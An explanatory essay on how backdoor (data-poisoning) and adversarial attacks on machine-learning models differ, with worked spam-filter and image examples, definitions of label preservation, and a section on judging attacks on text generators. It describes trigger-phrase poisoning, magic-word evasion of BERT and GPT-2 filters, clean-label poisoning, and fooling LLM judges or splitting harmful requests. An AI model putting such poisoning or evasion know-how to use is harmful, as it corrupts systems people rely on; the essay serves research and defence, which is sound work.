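# Task-irrelevant features in backdoor and adversarial attacks, and how the two threat models differ

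## The two attacks and the terms needed to compare them

Adversarial attacks and backdoor attacks are two ways to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In an adversarial attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, for instance by changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the model gets the altered input wrong. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with the model's training. The trained model then works normally until an input contains a mark the attacker chose, such as a sticker on a road sign or a phrase in an email, which makes it give the output the attacker wants. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) traces research on attacks against machine learning back to spam filters, and a spam filter can illustrate both kinds of attack.

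### How a filter learns

A spam filter is a classifier: a function that takes an input, here an email, and returns one label from a fixed list, here "spam" or "legitimate". Nobody writes the function out by hand. A developer collects a training set of emails, each with a label written beside it (its recorded label), and chooses a type of function with many adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. A loss function L then turns each prediction into a penalty, which is close to zero when the filter gives the recorded label a high probability and large when it gives that label a low one. Training means looking for the parameters that make the average penalty over all n examples as small as possible. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write this as

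$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

where $x_i$ is the i-th email and $y_i$ its recorded label. The usual method is gradient descent: compute how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, move all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeat. Afterwards the developer checks the filter's accuracy on emails held back from training.

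That formula contains no definition of spam, so any property of the emails that correlates with the recorded labels can lower the average, and training will tend to pick it up. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function from an input to a number, such as how often "invoice" occurs in an email or how furry the animal in a photograph looks. They point out that training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor the features a person would use over others that predict the label equally well. For example, most of the legitimate mail in LingSpam, a standard collection of 2,827 emails, comes from a mailing list for linguists. The vocabulary of linguistics therefore does predict legitimate mail within that collection, and a filter trained on LingSpam can score well by relying on it.

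### Rewording a message after training

A spammer can't change a finished filter's parameters but fully controls the message. One long-standing tactic is to add words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tested a systematic version on filters built from two language models, BERT and GPT-2. They first trained a much simpler filter whose only input is a set of scores for how heavily each word figures in an email. They nudged these scores for a number of spam emails until the simple filter classified them as legitimate, then listed the words whose scores had moved most. From this list they kept only words that occurred in legitimate mail and never in spam. They inserted these "magic words" at various points in spam emails, either on their own or within sentences. The BERT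 and GPT-2 filters were also vulnerable to the altered emails, even though neither had been used to choose the words.

A spam email with a few extra words is still spam. Its true label, which is the label that a stated reference such as a human reader gives to the input in its current form, has not changed. Readers can disagree about true labels, though they are unlikely to in this case. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes a trained model err while the true label stays the same, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. In images, the change is usually much harder to notice than extra words in an email. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes pairs of images that look identical to the human eye but receive different labels from a model.

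Before any spammer used them, the magic words were good evidence that a message was legitimate. In the simple filter's training mail, every message containing one was legitimate.

### Planting messages before training

Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023), in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, attacked a spam filter through its training data. Their dataset, from the SpamAssassin project, held 1,045 usable spam emails and 4,031 legitimate ones, and they used 70% of it for training. They took a tenth of the training spam, about 73 messages, appended a quotation to each and changed the label from "spam" to "legitimate". They ran the experiment with two quotations, training a separate filter for each. One was a joke beginning "Roses are red, my screen is blue", and the other was Blaise Pascal's apology for writing a long letter because he lacked the time for a short one.

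Here the quotation is the trigger, the pattern the attacker uses to make the model produce a chosen output. That output, "legitimate", is the target label. Each message the attacker planted is a poisoned example, and the rest of the data is called clean data. A trigger need not be hidden. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, which also uses a spam filter as an example, Manoj and Blum (2021) require only that the trigger be innocuous, meaning that adding it doesn't change the true label.

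The poisoned filter learns by the same procedure described above. In its training set, some messages that look like spam have the recorded label "legitimate", and all of these end with the same quotation. Treating the quotation as strong evidence of legitimate mail lowers the loss on these messages without raising it on others, because no message with the recorded label "spam" contains the quotation.

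The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate. If T is the operation that adds the trigger and f the trained model, Turner and colleagues define it as

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

or in words, the share of inputs that receive the target label once they carry the trigger, counting only inputs that did not have that label to begin with. Without the exclusion, every legitimate email that the filter correctly let through would count as a success for the spammer. Roychoudhury and Veldanda's results, averaged over five runs per quotation, were these:

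| | Joke | Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean filter: accuracy on ordinary mail | 97.4% | 97.2% |
| Clean filter: spam with the quotation let through | 12.1% | 24.5% |
| Backdoored filter: accuracy on ordinary mail | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Backdoored filter: spam with the quotation let through | 100% | 99.4% |

A developer who tested the backdoored filter on ordinary held-out mail would notice nothing wrong, because none of that mail contains the trigger. The clean filter in the joke runs missed 9 of 157 unmarked spam emails, about 6%, so Pascal's sentence seems to have had some effect even before the poisoning (second row), perhaps because a line of ordinary prose looks like honest mail. A typical trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a photograph, has no predictive value until the attacker poisons the training data. The quotations nearly fit this description, and the poisoning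 accounts for the rise in missed spam from 12% or 25% to almost all of it.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added only around 50 images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 and reached an attack success rate above 90%. Their attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Such an attacker still has to tamper with the training data and later present an input that carries the trigger. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the input.

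### Limits on a perturbation, and training against it

Most experiments on either attack use images, and three collections recur:

- MNIST holds small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in ten classes such as birds, frogs and horses, with 50,000 for training.
- ImageNet is far larger, with over a million photographs in a thousand categories in its most common version.

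An adversarial attack needs a limit on what the attacker may change. A spammer free to rewrite everything could replace the advertisement with an invitation to lunch, and the filter would be right to let it pass. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore begin with a perturbation set S, the collection of changes that the attacker may make. For images the commonest choice allows every pixel value to change by at most ε. The images within reach of x then form what mathematicians call an ε-ball around it (in full, an ℓ∞-ball, after the measure of distance that looks only at the largest single change):

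$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

With ε = 8/255, each colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may change by up to 8. The ball only roughly approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can move it far outside the ball, though nobody would notice. Mądry and colleagues leave better measures of similarity to later work. For emails, the limit might be the number of words added.

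To find a damaging change inside the ball, the attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, much as training does for each parameter, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, repeats this step and brings any pixel that has moved more than ε back within that limit.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had earlier used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of full size ε. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. People can see a change that large, but they still read the digits easily.

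The obvious remedy is to train on the altered inputs. Adversarial training replaces each example with the worst version of it that the perturbation set permits, and Mądry and colleagues express it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ with the highest loss for the current parameters. The outer part is ordinary training on the altered inputs, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and altered digits, the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained with the stronger repeated search. Against the strongest attacks they tried, accuracy stayed above 89% on MNIST but was only 46% on CIFAR-10. NIST still counts adversarial training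 among the most promising defences against adversarial examples, although it somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

The worst-case search in the formula changes the input but not y, which in practice is the recorded label. This matters for backdoors because adversarial training pushes the model to predict that label for every input in the ball, whether the label is correct or someone has tampered with it.

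### Poisoned examples with wrong and right labels

The spam in Roychoudhury and Veldanda's experiment carried a false label. This is dirty-label poisoning, and its weakness is that a person who reads the poisoned examples can see the mistake. Turner and colleagues planted 100 mislabeled images among 50,000 training images, ranked all the images by their loss under a separate, cleanly trained classifier, and found about 20 of the planted ones among the top 300.

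In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example is correctly labelled. An attacker whose target label is "bird" puts the trigger only on pictures of birds. (NIST instead defines a clean-label attacker as one who has no control over the labels.) Simply adding the trigger to such pictures hardly works. In Turner and colleagues' tests, even a poisoning rate of 25% brought the attack success rate above one half for only one class. A clear picture of a bird already contains enough evidence for the label "bird", so learning the trigger as well reduces the loss very little. Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder for a model to recognise before adding the trigger, while keeping them recognisable to people. One of their two methods was an adversarial perturbation computed on a separate model. An adversarial perturbation can thus be part of a backdoor attack, where its purpose is to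 weaken the other evidence for the label so that the model learns to rely on the trigger.

### First descriptions

By 2004, spam researchers had described the evasion of simple filters, according to NIST's history of the field. The modern study of adversarial attacks dates from 2013. In December of that year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" and reported that every image tried on every network studied had a nearly indistinguishable version that the network got wrong. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 paper that went online in 2017, independently developed a gradient-based search. The fast gradient sign method followed in December 2014.

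Gu and colleagues described backdoors in neural networks later, in August 2017. In their scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a model or downloads a finished one. Their digit classifier classified MNIST images accurately unless a small mark appeared in the corner. In December 2017, Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor with poisoned data alone, without interfering with the training process.

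Gu and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as bugs in honestly trained models, and of a backdoor as something the attacker puts there. The spam filter complicates this contrast. Adding either the magic words or Pascal's sentence can get an advertisement past a filter, though it is still an advertisement. But the magic words already predicted legitimate mail in untampered data, while the quotation got nearly all its effect from 73 false labels. In what sense, then, do both attacks use features that are irrelevant to the task?

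## How the correct label of a manipulated input is decided

A feature is irrelevant to a task if it can change without changing the true label. Whether an attack uses such features therefore depends on who decides the true label of the altered input. For the spam emails, any human reader could decide it. The formal definitions of both attacks instead use a function that always gives the correct label.

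### The condition that both definitions share

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call this function an oracle, O. In their experiments a panel of people plays the part. Suppose an attacker's algorithm turns an input x into x\*. Then x\* is a perturbation-based adversarial example if the model's output differs between x and x\* while

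$$O(x^*) = O(x)$$

For backdoors, Manoj and Blum call the function the true labeler, h\*. They describe the trigger as a patch function, which turns an input into the same input with the trigger added. A patch function is fully consistent with h\* if, for every possible input,

$$h^*(\text{patch}(x)) = h^*(x)$$

Both equations require the manipulation to preserve the true label, and they differ only in their symbols. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) likewise groups the two attacks together as cases where a model's predictions are inconsistent with people's.

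The equations differ in how many inputs they cover. An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation for one input, and only that input has to keep its label. A trigger has to work on many inputs and may change the true label of some, so Manoj and Blum also allow for partial consistency. A patch function is 1 − β consistent if it preserves the true label with probability 1 − β on an input drawn from the data.

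They illustrate this with a linear rule, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds the results, and picks one of two labels depending on whether the total is positive or negative. Some triggers change the input in ways that don't affect the total, so they preserve the label of every possible input. Others shift the total, but too little to move any real example across the boundary between the classes. These triggers could still change the label of an unusual input closer to the boundary.

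### Three tests of error

Once the attacker has changed x into x′, the model h gives an answer h(x′), and researchers have compared that answer with three different things. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, separate the resulting tests, writing c for the function that gives the true label:

- **Prediction change:** the model's answer differs from its earlier answer, h(x′) ≠ h(x).
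- **Corrupted instance:** the answer differs from the true label of the original input, h(x′) ≠ c(x).
- **Error region:** the answer differs from the true label of the altered input, h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

If the model was right about x and the change preserves the true label, all three tests agree. Otherwise they can disagree, even in a simple example. Suppose a message is truly spam exactly when it asks for money, but a filter marks a message as spam only when it both asks for money and contains a link. The attacker may add or remove one of these properties.

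| Original message | Attacker's change | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and link | Removes the link | Error | Error | Error |
| Request and link | Removes the request | Error | Error | No error |
| Neither | Adds a request | No error | No error | Error |
| Request only | Adds a link | Error | No error | No error |

Removing the link is an ordinary adversarial attack, since the message is still spam and now gets through. Removing the request makes the message harmless, so the filter is right to let it through, but two of the tests count this as a failure. When the attacker adds a request to a harmless message, the message becomes spam and the filter lets it through, but only the error-region test detects the mistake. In the last row, the added link makes the filter catch spam it had missed, which the prediction-change test would count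 as a successful attack.

The prediction-change and error-region tests can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that require several yes-or-no properties at once, on inputs where each property is present half the time. If a filter requires 20 properties and the true rule requires 2, their formulas give an average of about 10 changes to a message before the filter's answer flips, but at most 3 before its answer is wrong. Such a filter calls nearly everything legitimate, so an attacker only has to turn a harmless message into spam. A filter identical to the true rule can never be wrong, but its answers can still change when the message does, which counts against it under the prediction-change test. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region test as the default definition, even where researchers have to estimate it by other means.

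Researchers usually have to assume that a manipulated input keeps its original label, because its true class, c(x′), is seldom available. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, could compute it for an artificial task in which each input consists of several groups of numbers and the true class is the group with the largest total. They recalculated the totals after each attack and counted the attack as a success only if the true class had not changed. No such formula exists for photographs, so they used the original label for CIFAR-10 and other image collections.

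Adversarial training and the usual attack success rate for backdoors also rely on the original label. This is safe only if the manipulation doesn't change the input's true label.

### Why an ε-ball only approximates label preservation

Under the broadest definition, an adversarial example is any input constructed so that the model and the oracle label it differently. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that this definition is hard to work with because someone has to consult the oracle about every candidate. Researchers therefore restrict the attacker to a small ball around the original image and assume that every image in the ball has the same label as the original.

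That assumption can fail because the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it alters the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple. The change had a size of 19 in the ℓ2-norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. When they added random noise of the same size to the original photograph, the goldfinch was still clearly visible. An ℓ2 ball that contains the harmless noise therefore also contains the pineapple image, which has a different correct label. The same problem arises in any image dataset with small objects, since covering a small object takes only a small change.

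A better measure of distance would put every image with the same true label as an image x closer to x than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues show that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. With the measure and one labelled example of each class, one could classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

### Changed digits that models did not notice

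If some changes inside the ball alter the true label, a model can also be wrong because its output stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues call x\* an invariance-based adversarial example when the attacker's change leaves the model's output the same but O(x\*) ≠ O(x). The added request for money in the table above is an example. In their terms, a perturbation-based attack exploits a model's excessive sensitivity to task-irrelevant changes, while an invariance-based attack exploits its excessive invariance to task-relevant ones. For instance, no perturbation can change the output of a model that gives every input the same label, but that model mislabels every input that belongs to another class.

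Jacobsen and colleagues made such examples from MNIST digits by altering a test image to resemble a close match from the training images of other digits. When searching for the match, they allowed for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. In one version they limited the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0-norm) and altered about 26 of the 784 on average. In the other they could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the ℓ∞-norm). They did not use a classifier to guide the search, so the images were not tailored to any particular one.

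Forty people viewed 100 images of each type, mixed with ordinary digits. Their most common answer differed from the original label for 55% of the images with few changed pixels and for 21% of the other type. When at least 70% of viewers had to agree on the same new label, the figures were 48% and 14%. People hardly ever mislabeled the ordinary digits.

Jacobsen and colleagues then gave the successful images to models built to resist perturbations. None of these models agreed with people on more than 58% of the images with few changed pixels, or on more than 5% of the others. The 5% was a single image, which a model trained for a different norm classified correctly, and the other robust models got none of that group right. But an undefended network scored 54% and 0%, so these results alone could not show that robust training caused the disagreement with people. Tramèr and colleagues provided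 stronger evidence a year later, reporting that an undefended network scored 80% and 33%, better than every robust model in the comparison.

They also trained a series of models against perturbations of increasing size and found that the larger the ε, the less often the model's labels for the altered digits matched people's. To explain this, they consider the smallest change that would give an image a different true label. Because the norm doesn't match human judgment, some larger change will leave the true label the same. A model that resists only changes below the critical size may still misclassify the image after the larger, harmless change. A model that keeps its answer constant over a wider ball must mislabel the image after the smaller change that altered its true label. No single radius prevents both mistakes, but this is a limit of training with norm balls, since a classifier that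 always gave the true label would make neither.

One model in the study had a certificate, a mathematical proof that it would still give at least 87% of MNIST test images their correct original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. One of the researchers then altered 50 more digits by hand, and the model's agreement with people fell to 12%. The proof is sound, but it applies to the corrupted-instance test, while people were judging by the error-region test.

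An attack can make an image stop fitting its original label even under a limit of 8/255 per pixel, which is the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and much tighter than 0.4. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked 10,000 images, and their most robust model misclassified 2,629 of them. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the misclassified images. The researchers accepted the original label if two of the four had given it, or if one person had given it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of the 727, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the model. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score only about 90% on the whole benchmark. The estimate is rough because all three people belonged to the research team, but each of them did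 much better on the same images before the attack.

Whether the original label still applies depends on the model under attack as well as the size of the change. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small perturbations computed on ordinary networks hardly affect what people see. With perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks, under an ℓ2 limit of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. As a model gets better at resisting meaningless changes, an attacker has to make more meaningful ones, which makes the original label less reliable.

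Some researchers don't use a norm to limit how much an attack can change an image. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating these unrestricted attacks, describes a common alternative requirement that a human annotator would give the original and altered images exactly the same label. This directly tests whether the correct label has stayed the same, but it requires human annotators.

### Recorded labels and true labels

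A backdoored model learns from the recorded labels of its training examples, but whether its answer to a triggered input is wrong depends on that input's true label. Manoj and Blum's definition of a successful attack covers only dirty-label poisoning, because it requires every poisoned example to have the target as its recorded label and a different true label. In a clean-label attack, the recorded labels are correct, and no error appears until someone adds the trigger to an input. For example, the model might answer "bird" when someone adds a small square to a picture of a frog.

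The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) finds that checking whether labels fit their images often exposes dirty-label poisoning, but clean-label examples pass simple versions of this check.

The learner is in a worse position than a human checker because it has only the records. Manoj and Blum also require that some classifier available to the learner fit both the clean and the poisoned examples without error, which the true labeler can't do in a dirty-label attack. In the spam experiment with 73 falsified messages, a filter that classified every email correctly would disagree with the records 73 times. The backdoored filter could agree with all of them, so fitting the records favours the wrong rule.

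In clean-label poisoning, the training examples don't determine how to label an image that has the square but isn't a bird. If the square appears only on birds, "answer 'bird' for birds" and "answer 'bird' for birds and for anything with the square" both fit every example. Which rule the model learns depends on which is easier to learn, so Turner and colleagues had to make the birds harder to recognise.

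Evidence against the poisoned rule has to come from something the attacker can't control. For instance, the separate classifier that exposed Turner and colleagues' mislabelled images had learned from 1,024 examples known to be clean. An assumption about the task can also help. Manoj and Blum study linear classifiers in a setting where a gap separates the true classes and the trigger moves an input by no more than that gap. They prove that, with enough clean and dirty-label examples, no such classifier can separate the training set with the expected gap, so a learner that knew the size of the gap could tell that something was wrong.

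### A trigger that covers the object

A small square in the corner of a photograph of a bird leaves the bird visible. If the square grows until it hides the bird, "bird" is no longer the true label, but no other label is obviously correct. Tramèr and colleagues handle such cases with an oracle that returns a "garbage class", written ⊥, for inputs that people can't label. They require a robust classifier to agree with the oracle only where the oracle assigns a real class. A model that labels a photograph of a plain square "frog" doesn't violate this requirement, because the image has no correct label.

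Manoj and Blum's framework has only two labels and no garbage class, but partial consistency can describe many of the same cases. Suppose a trigger hides the object in 5% of photographs and leaves the correct label unchanged in the rest. If a hidden object counts as a changed label, the trigger is 0.95 consistent. If the trigger hides objects equally often in the photographs used to measure attack success, about five percentage points of a 100% success rate may come from images that no longer have a correct label.

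The overstatement is worse when the trigger depicts the target class. An attacker could cover a frog with a large picture of a bird, and a model that answered "bird" would be right. This would still count as a successful attack in the usual success rate, because the original label was "frog". Only relabeling the altered image would show that the model made no mistake and that the patch changed task-relevant content.

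### Text generators

A language model that writes free text has no single correct output for a given prompt. The natural counterpart of the true label is the set of acceptable responses, and a trigger is innocuous if adding it leaves this set unchanged. Ending a question with "kind regards" shouldn't affect which answers are acceptable, so a model that responds to those words with insults has a backdoor. Adding "answer in French" does change the set, so the model should reply in French. Irrelevance is harder to judge in prompts than in images because any phrase in a prompt might be an instruction, while a coloured square in an image is usually clearly irrelevant.

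Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that without one well-defined task, whether an attack succeeded is partly subjective. Developers aim for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but "harmful" has no formal definition. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that developers train their models for different objectives, yet some benchmarks apply one standard to all of them, for example by treating compliance with copyright as a security property. The same paper notes that a model can respond to one prompt in many ways, so an evaluator has to compare whole distributions of responses.

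The condition that the manipulation preserve the true label also matters less when some outputs are wrong for any input. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, because the correct answer changes with the picture. But if a model should never give instructions for building explosives, giving them is a failure whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues report that some researchers think this makes the problem easier, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs, but they counter that the forbidden knowledge can take many forms and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent.

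Researchers often use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many judges count any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless, and an attacker may be able to fool the judge too. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while missing whatever the judge misses. Human judges can also be wrong, since someone without the relevant expertise may not know whether bomb-making instructions would work. The decision is easier when the attacker wants a specific action, such as sending an email that the user never asked for, because one can check whether the email was sent.

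## What makes a feature irrelevant to a task

Researchers use "irrelevant" in three ways. A feature may be irrelevant because it can change without changing the true label. This meaning comes from the rule that a manipulation must preserve that label. A feature may also be irrelevant because it carries no information about the label on clean data, or because people don't use it when they do the task themselves.

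*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a medical case in which these meanings conflict. A network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals relied on a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Each hospital places the token slightly differently, so its position helped the network predict the disease, presumably because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Moving the token would not change a diagnosis, and no doctor would consult it, but its position did carry information about whether a patient had pneumonia.

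Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on "spurious" correlations. The papers called a correlation spurious because the feature wasn't relevant to the task (104 papers), the correlation wouldn't hold on new data (126), a person wouldn't use the feature (53), or using it could do harm (80). Some papers gave several reasons. Only 12 used the usual statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal.

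### Predicting a label and changing it

Whether a feature predicts the label is independent of whether changing the feature changes the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows this with artificial food reviews. Each review has a subject ("the pizza" or "the sushi"), a linking phrase ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective ("delicious" or "disappointing"). Only the linking phrase and the adjective determine whether the label is positive or negative.

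Suppose 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" is then good evidence of a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" in any review does not change the sentiment.

Conversely, a feature that looks uninformative alone can be decisive in combination with another. Suppose half the positive reviews use "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half the negative ones use "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". "Was", "wasn't" and the two adjectives then each occur equally often with both labels, so none of them predicts the label by itself. Yet switching either the verb or the adjective in a review reverses its sentiment. Eisenstein expects such an exact balance to be vanishingly rare in real language.

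A feature that has no effect on the label can still predict it. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways this can happen. Something else may influence both the feature and the label, or the selection of the data may link them. For example, a collection might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict quality within the collection. An attacker who poisons a training set creates this kind of link deliberately, by choosing which examples carry the trigger and which labels go with them.

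### Nuisance variables

The idea that an irrelevant feature carries no information has a standard formal version. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance as a random variable n that affects the input x but is independent of the label y:

$$I(y; n) = 0$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Typical nuisances are an object's position and rotation in a photograph. Achille and Soatto prove that, for any task with discrete labels, one can write the input as x = f(y, n), where n is independent of y. In principle, a nuisance variable can therefore contain everything about a photograph except its label.

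They also describe what a network should retain. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the input's information about the label, and minimal if it keeps as little else as possible. When the input fully determines the label, a sufficient representation is minimal exactly when it is as insensitive to nuisances as possible.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses "nuisance" in a different sense. A change to an input is a nuisance perturbation if the true label stays the same, and a semantic one if the label changes. In one example, the task is to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. Rotating the point about the centre is a nuisance perturbation, while moving it to the other sphere is a semantic one.

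The two definitions often coincide, but they differ on non-robust features. Suppose a faint pixel pattern is common in photographs of frogs and rare elsewhere. Adding it to a picture of a horse is a nuisance perturbation, because the picture still shows a horse. But the pattern is not a nuisance variable in Achille and Soatto's sense, because it predicts the label. Two researchers who agree that a model should ignore nuisances could therefore disagree about whether it should ignore this pattern.

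### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define features in a way that separates predictive value from resistance to attack. They write the two labels as +1 and −1 and scale every feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, y \cdot f(x) \,\right] \ge \rho$$

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so a high average means that the feature is good evidence for the label. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input:

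$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, \inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta) \,\right] \ge \gamma$$

Δ(x) is the perturbation set, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach within it. A useful, non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero on ordinary data, but the worst permitted changes push the average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong label.

Human judgment affects the choice of Δ, although it isn't a term in either formula, because researchers pick a perturbation set that they expect people to disregard. The same feature can be robust under a limit of 2/255 per pixel and non-robust under 8/255. Like adversarial training, the second formula relies on the original label.

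The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is somewhat broader than Ilyas and colleagues intended. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets it, though the predictive value comes entirely from the robust part. They acknowledge this, but say their experiments rule out such mixtures as an explanation of their results, because a model trained on them wouldn't have generalised.

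Usefulness is also relative to one labelled task. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether non-robust features are useful more generally, as ordinary image features are. According to a summary in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), they perform much worse than robust features in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. But the same summary notes that they remain useful for classification, which is all the formula requires.

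### How far people ignore adversarial perturbations

The claim that people don't use a feature can be tested, and for adversarial perturbations it isn't quite true. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of a photograph and asked which looked more like something not in it, such as a cat. One version had a perturbation that made networks more likely to answer "cat". The other had the same perturbation flipped left to right, which kept its size but broke its alignment with the image. The limit on pixel changes ranged from 2 to 16 on the 0–255 scale, and people could look for as long as they liked.

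People chose the "cat" version about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, on average. The effect was similar when the other version carried a perturbation towards a different class. This is a small bias in a forced choice between nearly identical pictures, and people could show it without mistaking the photograph for a cat.

The earlier study *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was weak, varied widely between participants and images, and fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers. Some of the remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. The study asked people to choose labels for adversarial images, whereas Veerabadran and colleagues compared versions of a single image, which can reveal a much fainter influence.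 The evidence suggests that people hardly use these features and that the features almost never determine what people see.

### Four features compared

The table applies the three meanings to four features. "Yes" means the feature is irrelevant in that column's sense.

| Feature | Can change without changing the true label | Carries no information about the label | People don't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
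| Shape of the object | No | No | No |
| Non-robust texture | Yes | No | Yes, very nearly |
| Artificial trigger before poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial trigger after poisoning | Yes | Yes on clean data, no in the poisoned training set | Yes |

"Shape" here means whatever in the outline distinguishes a bird from a frog, not the exact outline, which changes when the bird raises a wing. "Texture" means a fine pattern that a small perturbation can reverse. A leopard's spots are also texture, but people see them and use them to recognize the animal.

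Poisoning only creates a correlation between a red square and a recorded label in a particular training set. It doesn't make the square part of what makes something a bird, or lead people to look for red squares when identifying birds.

The last two rows describe artificial triggers, but natural objects can also be triggers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used hats as a trigger by pasting them onto ImageNet pictures of cats. Hats already occur in ImageNet, though rarely, so they may carry a little information before any poisoning. Khaddaj and colleagues also found that adding a tennis ball to other pictures made an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", without any change to the training data. A tennis ball is relevant in all three senses: it predicts the label "tennis ball", people use it to choose that label, and adding one to a picture may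 make the label correct. The case for calling the exploited feature irrelevant is therefore weaker for a tennis ball than for a red square.

### A model with three inputs

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how both attacks can succeed while the true label stays the same. Each input consists of three numbers, and its true label is the sign of x₁. In clean data the label y is equally often +1 and −1, and

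$$x_1 = y, \qquad x_2 = 0.1y, \qquad x_3 = 0$$

So x₁ plays the part of the object's shape, x₂ of a non-robust texture, and x₃ of a trigger that never occurs in clean data. A linear model answers with the sign of its score, the weighted total of the three numbers. With weights (1, 20, 0), its score on clean data is

$$1 \cdot y + 20 \cdot 0.1y + 0 = 3y$$

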